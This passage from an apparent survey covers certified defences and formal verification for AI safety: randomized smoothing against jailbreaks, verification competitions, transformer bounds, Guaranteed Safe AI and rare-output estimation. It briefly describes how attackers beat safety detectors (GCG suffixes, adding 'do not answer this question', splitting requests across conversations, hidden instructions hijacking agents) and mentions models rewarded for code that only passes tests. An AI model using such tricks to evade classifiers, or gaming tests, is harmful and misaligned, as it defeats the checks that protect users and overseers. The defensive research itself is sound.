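The attack tests don't depend on the theorem. GCG succeeded 84.2% of the time against the original model and 1.2% against the smoothed one. That suggests the defence is useful in practice, but a certificate was supposed to provide stronger evidence than tests like these.

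### Noise on images shown to a language model

Many language models also accept pictures, and the original method works on pictures with little change. An attacker can alter a picture so that the model answers a harmful question it would otherwise refuse. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep the written question fixed, add normally distributed noise to the picture, and collect a reply for each noisy copy. A second language model labels each reply harmful or harmless. If most replies are labelled harmless, Cohen and colleagues' formula gives a radius within which no altered picture can change that majority.

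Seferis and colleagues tested this on LLaVA 1.6, an open model, and found radii similar to those for image classifiers. They also proved that the bound holds even when the judge makes mistakes, as long as it errs less than half the time and equally often in both directions. An attacker might break the second condition by finding harmful replies that the judge tends to miss.

The certificate applies to one exact wording of the question, so changing a word requires a new certificate. Seferis and colleagues describe how to add noise to text prompts as an open problem, since language has no direct equivalent of normally distributed noise. They also suggest certifying robots that choose from a fixed list of commands, such as "base-stop". The output of such a robot's model is already a label, so it needs no judge, except perhaps to correct typing errors.

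### What a certificate costs

The table compares the defences by how much usefulness they lose and how many times they run a model for each input.

| Defence | Effect on usefulness | Model runs per input |
|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | Flags more harmless prompts as it erases more tokens | 21 for a suffix of up to 20 tokens |
| Chen and colleagues | No false alarms on the harmless test requests | 100,000 to 1 million |
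| Seferis and colleagues | The vote produces a verdict, not a reply | 100 to 10,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | 91.0% accuracy on film reviews and 84.3% on news, with a small open model | 1,000 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 67.9% on MMLU when keeping 70% of tokens | 100,000 |

Some of these runs are short because a detector produces only one word, and a system can process many copies in parallel. On four data-centre chips, Seferis and colleagues processed 50 or fewer noisy images in about 1.6 seconds and 100 in 2.8 seconds. However, 100 images gave only about half the radius that 10,000 did. A hundred runs per request is still far more than developers accept for a safeguard. Anthropic looked for savings even when its classifiers added less than a quarter to running costs.

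Chen and colleagues argue that a developer can do the compute-intensive certification before release and then use only one run per user request. That works if a single run is likely to give the certified answer. Their certificates guarantee only that the detector flags a few copies of an attack in every 100,000, so in the worst case a single run would nearly always miss the attack. They acknowledge that the low threshold makes their method hard to use in practice.

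OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not mention certificates in the safety documents described earlier, so certified robustness counts as absent from frontier models.

### The case for a narrow guarantee

Researchers who work on certificates know that certificates cover little, but they defend them mainly on the grounds that the alternatives keep failing. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* argues that a defence without a formal guarantee remains vulnerable to attackers who know how it works, while a certificate holds against every attack in a stated set.

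Chen and colleagues supply evidence for the first part of this. They improved GCG, an attack that searches over tokens. The model receives text, however, and may split it into different tokens from the ones the attack chose. After they fixed this mismatch, an added string of 20 tokens defeated nearly every deterministic (non-random) defence they tried, including a filter for improbable text and a reminder to behave responsibly. Across four defences and three open models, robustness was 0% in every case but one, where it was 2%.

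Defences that add random noise appeared to do much better, with 62% to 88% robustness against the same attack. Chen and colleagues don't trust those figures, because the randomness disrupts the attacker's search without removing the weakness. The automated search failed to find anything as simple as adding the words "do not answer this question", which is enough to make a detector call a harmful request safe. Testing against an attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, which the next attack may reduce, while a certificate gives a lower limit that holds against later attacks too.

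This argument is strongest when something outside the model limits what the attacker can control. For example, a company might fix the wording of every request and let outsiders supply only a picture, or a program might add a short customer comment to the end of a standard prompt.

Adding noise can also make a model less safe against attacks the certificate does not cover. When the attacker put examples of harmful replies in the prompt, Vicuna 7B resisted 66% of the time without any defence, but only 16% of the time with one of the noise-based defences that Chen and colleagues certify. This is possibly because the step that cleans up the noisy text reworded the requests in a less obviously harmful way. Chen and colleagues say that simple measures such as safety training and a better-worded prompt may be far more practical than their method, because real attackers usually know little about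 the system they attack.

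## Formal verification of neural networks

Formal verification tries to prove properties of a network's own answers directly from its weights, and a successful proof holds with certainty. Randomized smoothing instead certifies a vote over many noisy copies of an input, with a small chance of error.

### The verification problem

Let f(x) be a network's output for an input x. A verifier takes the network, a set X of inputs and a property ψ that the output should have. It has to decide whether

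for all x in X, ψ( f(x) ) holds.

For robustness, X is the perturbation ball around one image, and ψ requires the correct label to have the highest score. For the collision-avoidance networks of Katz and colleagues, X can be every situation in which the other aircraft is far away, and ψ can require the network to advise "clear of conflict".

In practice, verifiers search for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output violates ψ. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verifier's answer that none exists is much harder to check. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a long-term goal is for tools to output a proof as well.

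Some properties are impossible to state precisely. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) points out that nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that a neural network would probably be unnecessary if someone could. Researchers therefore verify properties they can write down, such as robustness or a credit-scoring network's indifference to sensitive facts about the applicant.

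### Reluplex and NP-completeness

Most networks that researchers verify use ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. If it were known which units were on (positive) and which were off, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and linear programming could verify it quickly. But n units have up to 2^n on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10^90 for a collision-avoidance network with 300 units.

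Reluplex, the 2017 tool from Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It starts by allowing a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs these violations one at a time. It checks a unit's on and off cases separately only when repeated repairs of that unit fail, so it usually avoids checking most of the possible on/off patterns.

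Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that the proof translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a verification problem. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c".

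A small network can represent a list of 3-SAT clauses. Each variable is an input between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning true. For the clause "a or b or not c", the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause is false (c is 1 while a and b are 0) and 0 for every other combination of 0s and 1s. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, one per clause, so with 0s and 1s as inputs it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The second output sums ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) over all variables, which is 0 only if each variable is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that can determine whether the first output can reach 1 while the second is 0 can therefore solve 3-SAT.

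A verification method that took only polynomial time on every ReLU network would prove that P equals NP. Most computer scientists expect that P and NP differ, though no one has proved it. If they do differ, every exact method will take more than polynomial time on some networks. Most language models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin argue that verifying these networks is at least as hard.

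NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, so it doesn't rule out verifying a particular large network. Four tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 tasks in a benchmark built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables.

### Interval bounds and linear bounds

Most current tools start by calculating bounds, a range that is guaranteed to contain each output. The simplest method is interval bound propagation. It takes a range for every input and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer:

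lower(y) = W⁺ × lower(x) + W⁻ × upper(x) + b

upper(y) = W⁺ × upper(x) + W⁻ × lower(x) + b

W⁺ contains the layer's positive weights, W⁻ its negative weights, and b a constant for each unit. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero. The calculation takes about as much compute as running the network twice.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example of the weakness of intervals. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and let

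y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂.

Both y₁ and y₂ lie in [−2, 2], so interval arithmetic puts their sum in [−4, 4]. But the sum equals 2x₁, so its true range is [−2, 2]. It could reach 4 only if y₁ and y₂ were both 2, which would require x₂ to be 1 and −1 at once. Interval arithmetic overestimates the range because it ignores the fact that y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs.

CROWN, a method from 2018, tracks this dependence. It works backward from the output, replacing each layer's values with their formulas in terms of the previous layer, until the bounds are linear functions of the inputs. In the example, x₂ cancels out, and CROWN gets the exact range.

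A ReLU is not linear, so CROWN encloses it between two straight lines. If a unit's weighted sum z can be anywhere from l (negative) to u (positive), then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. With z in [−2, 2], the upper line is z/2 + 1. At z = 0 this allows an output of 1, when the true output is 0. A unit that is always on or always off within X needs no such approximation. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to make the final bounds as tight as possible.

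CROWN needs more computation than interval arithmetic. It has to compute the range of a unit's weighted sum before it can draw the two lines for that unit, and computing these ranges normally takes a separate backward pass for each layer.

### How the slack grows with depth

The formulas for y₁ and y₂ can serve as a network layer that is repeated many times. The interval bounds double in width with every layer, while the true range doubles only with every second layer. After two layers, the bounds are twice as wide as the true range. After 20 layers, the true range is ±1,024, but interval arithmetic gives about ±1.05 million.

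Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a similar effect on real digit classifiers with 256 units per layer, after replacing some of CROWN's intermediate ranges with interval bounds. The lower bounds on the outputs hardly changed in a two-layer network, but changed by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one. A classifier's scores usually differ by far less than that, so the bounds would be too loose to prove anything useful.

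CROWN's bounds also loosen with depth, though more slowly. Each unit that could be either on or off adds looseness, which widens the ranges CROWN uses for later layers.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose to show whether a property holds, a verifier can split the problem into smaller ones. It might assume that one unit is on in one branch and off in the other, or cut the input region in half. It then recomputes the bounds for each part, discards the parts where the new bounds prove the property, and splits the rest again. Each round of splitting can double the number of parts, so the amount of computation grows exponentially in the worst case.

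α,β-CROWN, the leading tool, builds these on-off assumptions into its bound calculations, which lets a GPU process thousands of parts at the same time. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, it worked through 49,888 parts in ten rounds for a small digit classifier.

| Method | Takes in | Returns | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | A range for every input | A range for every output | About two runs of the network |
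| CROWN | A range for every input | Two linear functions of the inputs for every output | Roughly one backward pass per layer |
| Branch and bound | Input ranges, a property and a time limit | A proof, a counterexample or no answer in time | Exponential in the worst case |

A verification method is sound if it never returns "proved" for a property that is false. It is complete if it always proves or disproves the property given enough time. Interval bounds and CROWN are sound but incomplete, because they return "unknown" when the bounds are too loose. Branch and bound can be both sound and complete.

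A verification method that is sound on paper can still give wrong results when run as a program, because the proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing neural network verifiers cannot rule out faults in the software that runs a network. The largest network in its benchmark for checking that software has only 170,000 parameters. Verifiers also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools returned at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample.

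### What the tools can verify

The best evidence on what verification tools can do comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. Each task consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it runs out of time. If two tools disagree, the one that reported a violation must supply a valid counterexample. Teams choose among three cloud machines of equal cost, and in 2026 most chose one with a single 24 GB GPU.

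Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the 2025 competition in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It used the same scoring and had seven ranked tools and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won both, and in 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track tasks (94%).

The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Vibecheck and the winner did poorly on many of the same benchmarks, which suggests that the remaining difficulty lies more in the methods than in the programming.

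The table shows α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Vision transformers (CIFAR-10) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
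| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, is about 1,800 times the size of the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved every VGG-16 task. Some of those tasks allowed only a single pixel to change, which probably keeps most of the network's units from switching between on and off.

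The vision transformers have two or three layers and correctly classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The tasks allow each pixel value to change by just 1/255. The 61.5% success rate applies to hard cases, because the benchmark's designers removed tasks that a simple method could prove and tasks where an attack found a counterexample.

Another tool, ACT, returned "proved" for all 200 of these tasks. No other tool refuted any of these results, but a false proof would be hard to catch here because the designers had filtered out the known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score is weak evidence.

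The sentence classifiers are the competition's closest link to language models, but the proofs don't cover a language model. Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. A network with 128 hidden units then uses these numbers to decide, for example, whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. The verifier checks only that small network, on a range of inputs (a "box") that includes a sentence and several paraphrases. A new paraphrase could fall outside the box. The property held for 418 boxes and failed for 662, although some counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence.

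Even networks trained to be easy to certify are hard to verify. One such CIFAR-10 classifier is 57% accurate on unaltered images, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that 35% of its test answers were both correct and robust to changes of up to 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network was about 74% accurate under attack at the same limit, but without a proof of robustness. Across six networks trained for certification, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 tasks within 1,000 seconds each.

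Language models are far larger than any network in the competition. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, has almost 60 times as many parameters as VGG-16. Kimi K2 has roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer. The safety documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic described earlier contain no formal proofs about model behaviour, so formal verification counts as absent from frontier models.

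### Spreading the work over several GPUs

Standard verifiers keep a network's weights and all intermediate results on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to remove that limit by using two 48 GB GPUs and two techniques that developers use to train large language models.

The first, tensor parallelism, splits both the weights and the matrices that CROWN builds from them. It cut peak memory on each GPU from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB for a very wide network. However, Vorobyov and Ilyushin had to use interval bounds inside the split sections to avoid constant communication between the GPUs. This substitution caused the errors of up to 792 in the six-layer network.

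The second technique, fully sharded data parallelism, stores half of each weight matrix on each GPU and reassembles each matrix just before using it. The bounds were bit-for-bit identical to those from a single GPU, and peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

These savings disappeared with branch and bound, where most of the memory goes to the adjustable slopes in α-CROWN. The tool stores a separate slope for each unit, output condition and subproblem. For a digit classifier with 1.5 MB of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 GB. Splitting the weights across GPUs slightly increased memory use on each one, from 1,537 MB to 1,541 MB. A vision transformer with 0.3 MB of weights needed about 1 GB.

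Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes among GPUs. Their experiments used small networks and only two GPUs, so it's unclear how well this would work at a larger scale. A company with enough memory to run a large model would not necessarily have enough to verify it.

### Why transformers are harder

A ReLU's output depends on one number, so two straight lines can enclose it fairly tightly. A transformer's attention mechanism multiplies uncertain numbers together. For each pair of tokens, it multiplies a list of numbers from one token (the query) entry by entry with a list from the other (the key), then adds up the products to get a score.

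Suppose a query entry q and a key entry k both lie in [−1, 1]. A standard linear upper bound on their product is q − k + 1. This bound is exact at three corners of the square of possible values, but at q = 1 and k = −1 it gives 3, while the true product is −1. Swapping q and k gives the bound k − q + 1, which is exact at that corner but equally loose at the opposite one.

Taking the smaller of the two bounds would give a tighter bound at every point, but that bound is not linear, and keeping both for every product makes the number of cases grow exponentially. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) write the smaller bound using a ReLU and then apply existing methods for enclosing ReLUs between lines. They tested this on ten small models that classify text as positive or negative, and the method gave more precise results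 on most of 1,400 tasks. They still describe transformer verification as at a very early stage.

The next step in attention is the softmax, which turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K))

Each attention weight depends on the scores of all the tokens. With two tokens and scores in [−1, 1], each weight can range from 0.12 to 0.88. A verifier that bounds the weights separately allows both to be 0.88 at once, although they must add up to 1.

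*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves part of this problem exactly. If a verifier has only a separate range for each of K scores, the lowest possible value of a weighted sum of softmax outputs occurs with each score at either the top or bottom of its range. That leaves 2^K combinations, but sorting the tokens by their coefficients in the sum reduces the number to check to K + 1.

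On small attention models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, solving the softmax exactly over separate score ranges raised the share of certified images from 20.3% to 77.8%, with 16 tokens and pixel changes of up to 0.03. With all ten digits, it certified only 1.2%. In tests on artificial data, the share of cases it certified fell from 18% with 4 tokens to 0.7% with 16 and zero with 32 or more. The separate ranges omit that the scores all depend on the same input, and solving the softmax exactly can't restore that information.

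Layer normalisation is also hard to verify. It subtracts the average of a token's activations and divides by their standard deviation, so the verifier has to bound the result of dividing by an uncertain number. If that number could be close to zero, the range of possible results becomes enormous. The competition's vision transformers avoid this problem by using batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear step after training, so even the 61.5% result is for a simplified transformer.

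The work also grows with the square of the sequence length, because attention computes a score for every pair of tokens. With 1,000 tokens and 128 entries in each query, one attention head in one layer involves 128 million products, and each product adds slack to the bounds. Large language models have many heads and layers, and often receive much longer prompts.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an attempt to certify that the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, predicts the same next token under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the input. With changes of size 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. These certificates are not strict proofs, because they depend on a safety multiplier of 2 that the researchers checked by searching for violations. With a multiplier of 1.5, the method certified 54%, but some of those certificates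 were wrong.

### Where verification is useful

Verification has been most successful with small networks that have a few physically meaningful inputs and whose required behavior engineers can describe with inequalities. The standard example is a benchmark of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each network has five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and five possible instructions as outputs. Some of the original proof attempts took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 tasks with a limit of 116 seconds per task.

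The property held in 139 of those tasks and failed in 47. The failures are also useful to engineers because each counterexample is an exact situation in which the network breaks a rule.

For another engineering benchmark, Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, supplied networks that estimate how long a mechanical part will last. One of the properties checked is that the estimate moves in the right direction when a sensor reading changes. Seven tools settled all 62 tasks in this benchmark. In a separate benchmark, α,β-CROWN also settled 68 of 69 tasks that checked whether a network's plans for running a power grid stay close enough to the grid's physical limits.

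For small controllers, verification can cover every state the machine might operate in, not just inputs close to one example. One benchmark has networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters that certify a control system as safe. The verifier has to show that the network never approves an unsafe state and that a system in an approved state will remain in approved states. Three tools settled all 12 tasks.

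Most VNN-COMP tasks check a network on its own. When a network controls a machine, its output changes the machine's state, which becomes the network's next input. Sasaki et al. describe a separate 2026 competition for verifying this whole loop. The bounds must then cover many control steps, and they can loosen with each step as they do with each layer.

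## What could be proved about a language model

Suppose a verifier could handle a trillion parameters as easily as the 13,000 in an aircraft network. It would still need a set X of inputs and a property ψ that the outputs should have. For a language model, X could be every prompt the model can accept, but nobody has a satisfactory ψ.

### Trying to specify harmlessness

Most people want roughly this property: "the model never gives harmful help". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar example, a chatbot that never gives harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next. A developer could instead require that the model never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but a verifier would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from the weights. "Harm" is also vague, since people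 disagree about borderline cases.

A verifier for a language model checks text, but whether that text leads to harm also depends on what people do with it. Instructions for opening a common lock can help a homeowner who has lost a key or a burglar. If both type the same question and get the same reply, no property of the prompt and reply can distinguish the two cases.

One way to get a precise statement is to use a classifier. Let h be a network with fixed weights that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a harm score between 0 and 1, much as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. The specification is then

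for all x in X, h( x, f(x) ) < 0.5.

This is mathematically well defined, but proving it would guarantee much less safety than it seems to. A harmful reply that h wrongly scores at 0.4 satisfies the specification. The attackers who got Claude to call chemical reagents "food flavorings" were looking for replies of this kind, and the theorem would be true even if the model produced thousands of them. Someone could also spread a dangerous question over ten conversations, each harmless alone. A model that refuses every request would satisfy the specification too, so the developer would need a second one for usefulness.

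If a model picks its tokens at random, the statement that it never gives a bad reply is probably false. The model gives every token some probability, so any reply could appear unless the software removes unlikely tokens. The developer would have to settle for a limit on the probability of failure. With a limit of one in a million per reply, a service that sends a billion replies a day could still send a thousand bad ones.

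Training a model against the specification can make the specification less reliable. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable substitute for harm may match people's judgement in ordinary use but stop matching it once a system is optimised to satisfy it. If a developer kept adjusting the model until the verifier accepted it, the adjustments could favour replies for which h is wrong.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

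Dalrymple and colleagues propose proving something about the effects of a system's outputs. Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

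In one version, an AI system proposes an action and the verifier checks its predicted effects before the system acts. If the check fails, a simpler backup system takes over. For a self-driving car, the specification could be a ranked list of traffic and safety rules, and the world model would cover the car, the road and other drivers.

The guarantee depends on the world model being right. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

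People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. That is reasonable for a pedestrian, whose speed is limited. But a person could do almost anything after reading a reply, so a verifier that allowed for every reaction would have to block nearly every useful one.

### Objections and replies

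Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can represent the relevant parts of the world in symbols accurately enough to prove things about them. The Perseverance Mars lander's software had a formal guarantee, but it covered only programming errors. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only a fifth of the risk.

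Dickson also doubts that anyone could gather the necessary data. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Misinformation is no easier to model, because the builder of the world model can't know who will read a chatbot's reply, and a genuine photograph can mislead when it appears out of context.

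Nora Ammann, who now directs the main programme in this area, answers these points in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a world model doesn't have to be exact if it errs on the safe side. For example, an engineer can prove that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. For viruses, Ammann suggests rejecting any sequence that codes for a protein that could help the virus enter a human cell. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a body. In a reply to Dickson, Martinez Suñe adds that the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, because the specification can include probabilities.

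These replies are convincing for machines with well-understood physics but help much less with language models. Ammann concedes that the approach is not promising for chatbots because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. One commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone would build the cautious but accurate model of human psychology needed to rule out manipulation.

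Hatfield-Dodds, who developed a widely used software-testing tool, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that someone still has to show that a world model matches reality. He would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong. Ammann answers that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets others inspect them. This helps an auditor, although writing an assumption down doesn't make it easier to test.

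### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. It began in mid-2024 and runs to the end of 2027. The original plan was to show frontier AI doing valuable work behind a "gatekeeper" that checked its outputs, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

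In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a project to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the project's £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems.

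In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann also gives a political reason: timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity rather than on checking what a powerful AI does. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects with £22 million in funding will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

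### Proofs based on how a network works

Another option is to prove claims about the network itself, using an understanding of how it works to shorten the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 tiny transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each transformer had one layer and one attention head, and had learned to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

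A computer can run the network on all of the about 16.8 million possible sequences of four such numbers, but the researchers wanted a shorter proof. They found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copies the numbers it attends to. They also proved that a network is correct on a sequence if it is correct on certain simpler sequences built from the same numbers. These contain at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other.

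The table shows the average results. Guaranteed accuracy is the share of all sequences on which the proof shows the network to be correct.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Also use the explanation of the attention head | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2^21 | 34.9% |

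The first shortcut cuts the computation by a factor of about 4 million and lowers accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. The next one cuts the computation by only another factor of 16 and lowers accuracy by 25 points. Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they use a worst-case bound for every part of the network that the explanation leaves out.

Those worst-case assumptions add up quickly. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of four matrices in the attention calculation separately, the worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network don't build up. If they are right, the problem will be much worse in a model with dozens of layers, just as the bounds in ordinary verification loosen with depth.

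The method also needs a formal measure of success, which was easy to define here because finding the largest of four numbers has a clear correct answer. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method mainly as a way to test interpretability research, since a more faithful explanation should give a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof.

### Estimates of very rare outputs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the compact-proofs work, is trying to avoid worst-case assumptions by using heuristic arguments. These treat quantities as independent unless there is a known reason to think they are linked. Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. A proof has to allow for a total error of 100, while a heuristic argument gives a typical size of about 10. The heuristic estimate is far more useful if the errors are independent, but it can be badly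 wrong if they aren't.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating the probabilities of rare outputs on transformers with one, two and four layers. They chose outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and measured the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would probably not find even one example.

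Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, q, that makes the rare output more common, and then corrects for the change:

probability of the output under p = average over x drawn from q of [ p(x) / q(x) × 1(the output occurs) ]

Here p is the original distribution of inputs, and the last factor is 1 if the output occurs and 0 otherwise. If an input is 100,000 times as likely under q as under p, it gets a weight of 1/100,000 each time it produces the output. One version of the method finds suitable inputs with a search adapted from GCG, a jailbreak attack.

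The alternative, activation extrapolation, records the network's final activations on the 65,536 samples and splits each into two parts that are uncorrelated across the samples. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent, to make about 4.3 billion artificial samples. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output, so the method doesn't need an actual input that produces it.

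Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling usually did better. However, it fails whenever its search fails, and Wu and Hilton note that training a model to lower importance sampling's estimates would be ordinary adversarial training. They are still interested in extrapolation because it could detect a danger that no search has found. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no example of the rarest outputs and returns zero. Extrapolation tends to give estimates that are too high, because uncorrelated parts of a network's activations can still depend on each other.

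Researchers have begun to apply the idea to agents. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates rare failures of a fixed agentic model. The Alignment Research Center itself has moved to simpler cases. Its *Competing with sampling* describes a 2025 decision to focus on beating random sampling at predicting what networks output, and Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes theoretical work on small networks with random weights.

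The Alignment Research Center's long-term plan, described in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The estimate can be uncertain, but the plan still needs an exact definition of a good or bad output. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, the "bad" output was just a particular token.

### Translating a transformer into something simpler

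Researchers have long had good tools for verifying automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and move between a limited number of states. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn a one-layer transformer into an automaton whose moves have numerical weights. The method first rewrites the attention calculation as a running total, then fits an automaton to a table of the model's outputs.

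The table has a row and a column for every string up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and strings of at most two tokens, it would have about 10^20 entries, so the method as described can't be applied to a real language model.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a statistical test of whether a model's outputs are close to those of some automaton. The test needs only samples, so an outsider could use it on a commercial model. But closeness is a weak guarantee against rare harmful outputs. If the test allows the probabilities to differ by a total of 0.01 across all strings, the model could produce harmful text 0.5% of the time while the automaton never does.

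*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) studies C-RASP, a small programming language that can express many of the things transformers learn to do. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether brackets match by counting the opening and closing ones and noting any point where the closing ones outnumber the opening ones. The researchers translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that already has good verification tools. Learning and verifying each test program took at most 300 seconds.

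However, Jiang and colleagues learn the programs from examples of correct and incorrect strings, not from the weights of a trained transformer, so a proof about the program doesn't apply to any particular network. They also note that verifying transformers is undecidable in general, which means no algorithm can settle every case.

### Proofs about the code a model writes

When a language model writes software, the software can be verified even if the model can't. The model produces a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, and a small trusted program, called a kernel, checks every step of the proof. If the specification and the kernel are correct, the proof holds regardless of how the model found the code or whether the model is trustworthy.

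Some software tasks have clear specifications. If a model translates a program from C into Rust, the new version should behave the same way as the old one. A proof covers all inputs, while a set of tests covers only some, so requiring proofs in training would make it harder for a model to earn a reward for code that passes the tests but is wrong. Formal verification has good precedents in software written by people. The verified seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks in a US military research programme whose test vehicles included a helicopter.

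Verified software could also limit the damage an agent can do. For example, an email tool could come with a proof that it never sends an attachment to a new address without the user's approval. The guarantee would hold even if a hidden instruction had taken over the model, although the agent could still send something foolish to an approved address.

Hatfield-Dodds supports this kind of work but doesn't think it can replace research on the safety of the models themselves. Explicit programs are unlikely to match neural networks at what networks do best, so people will keep using unverified networks.

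### When proofs become cheap

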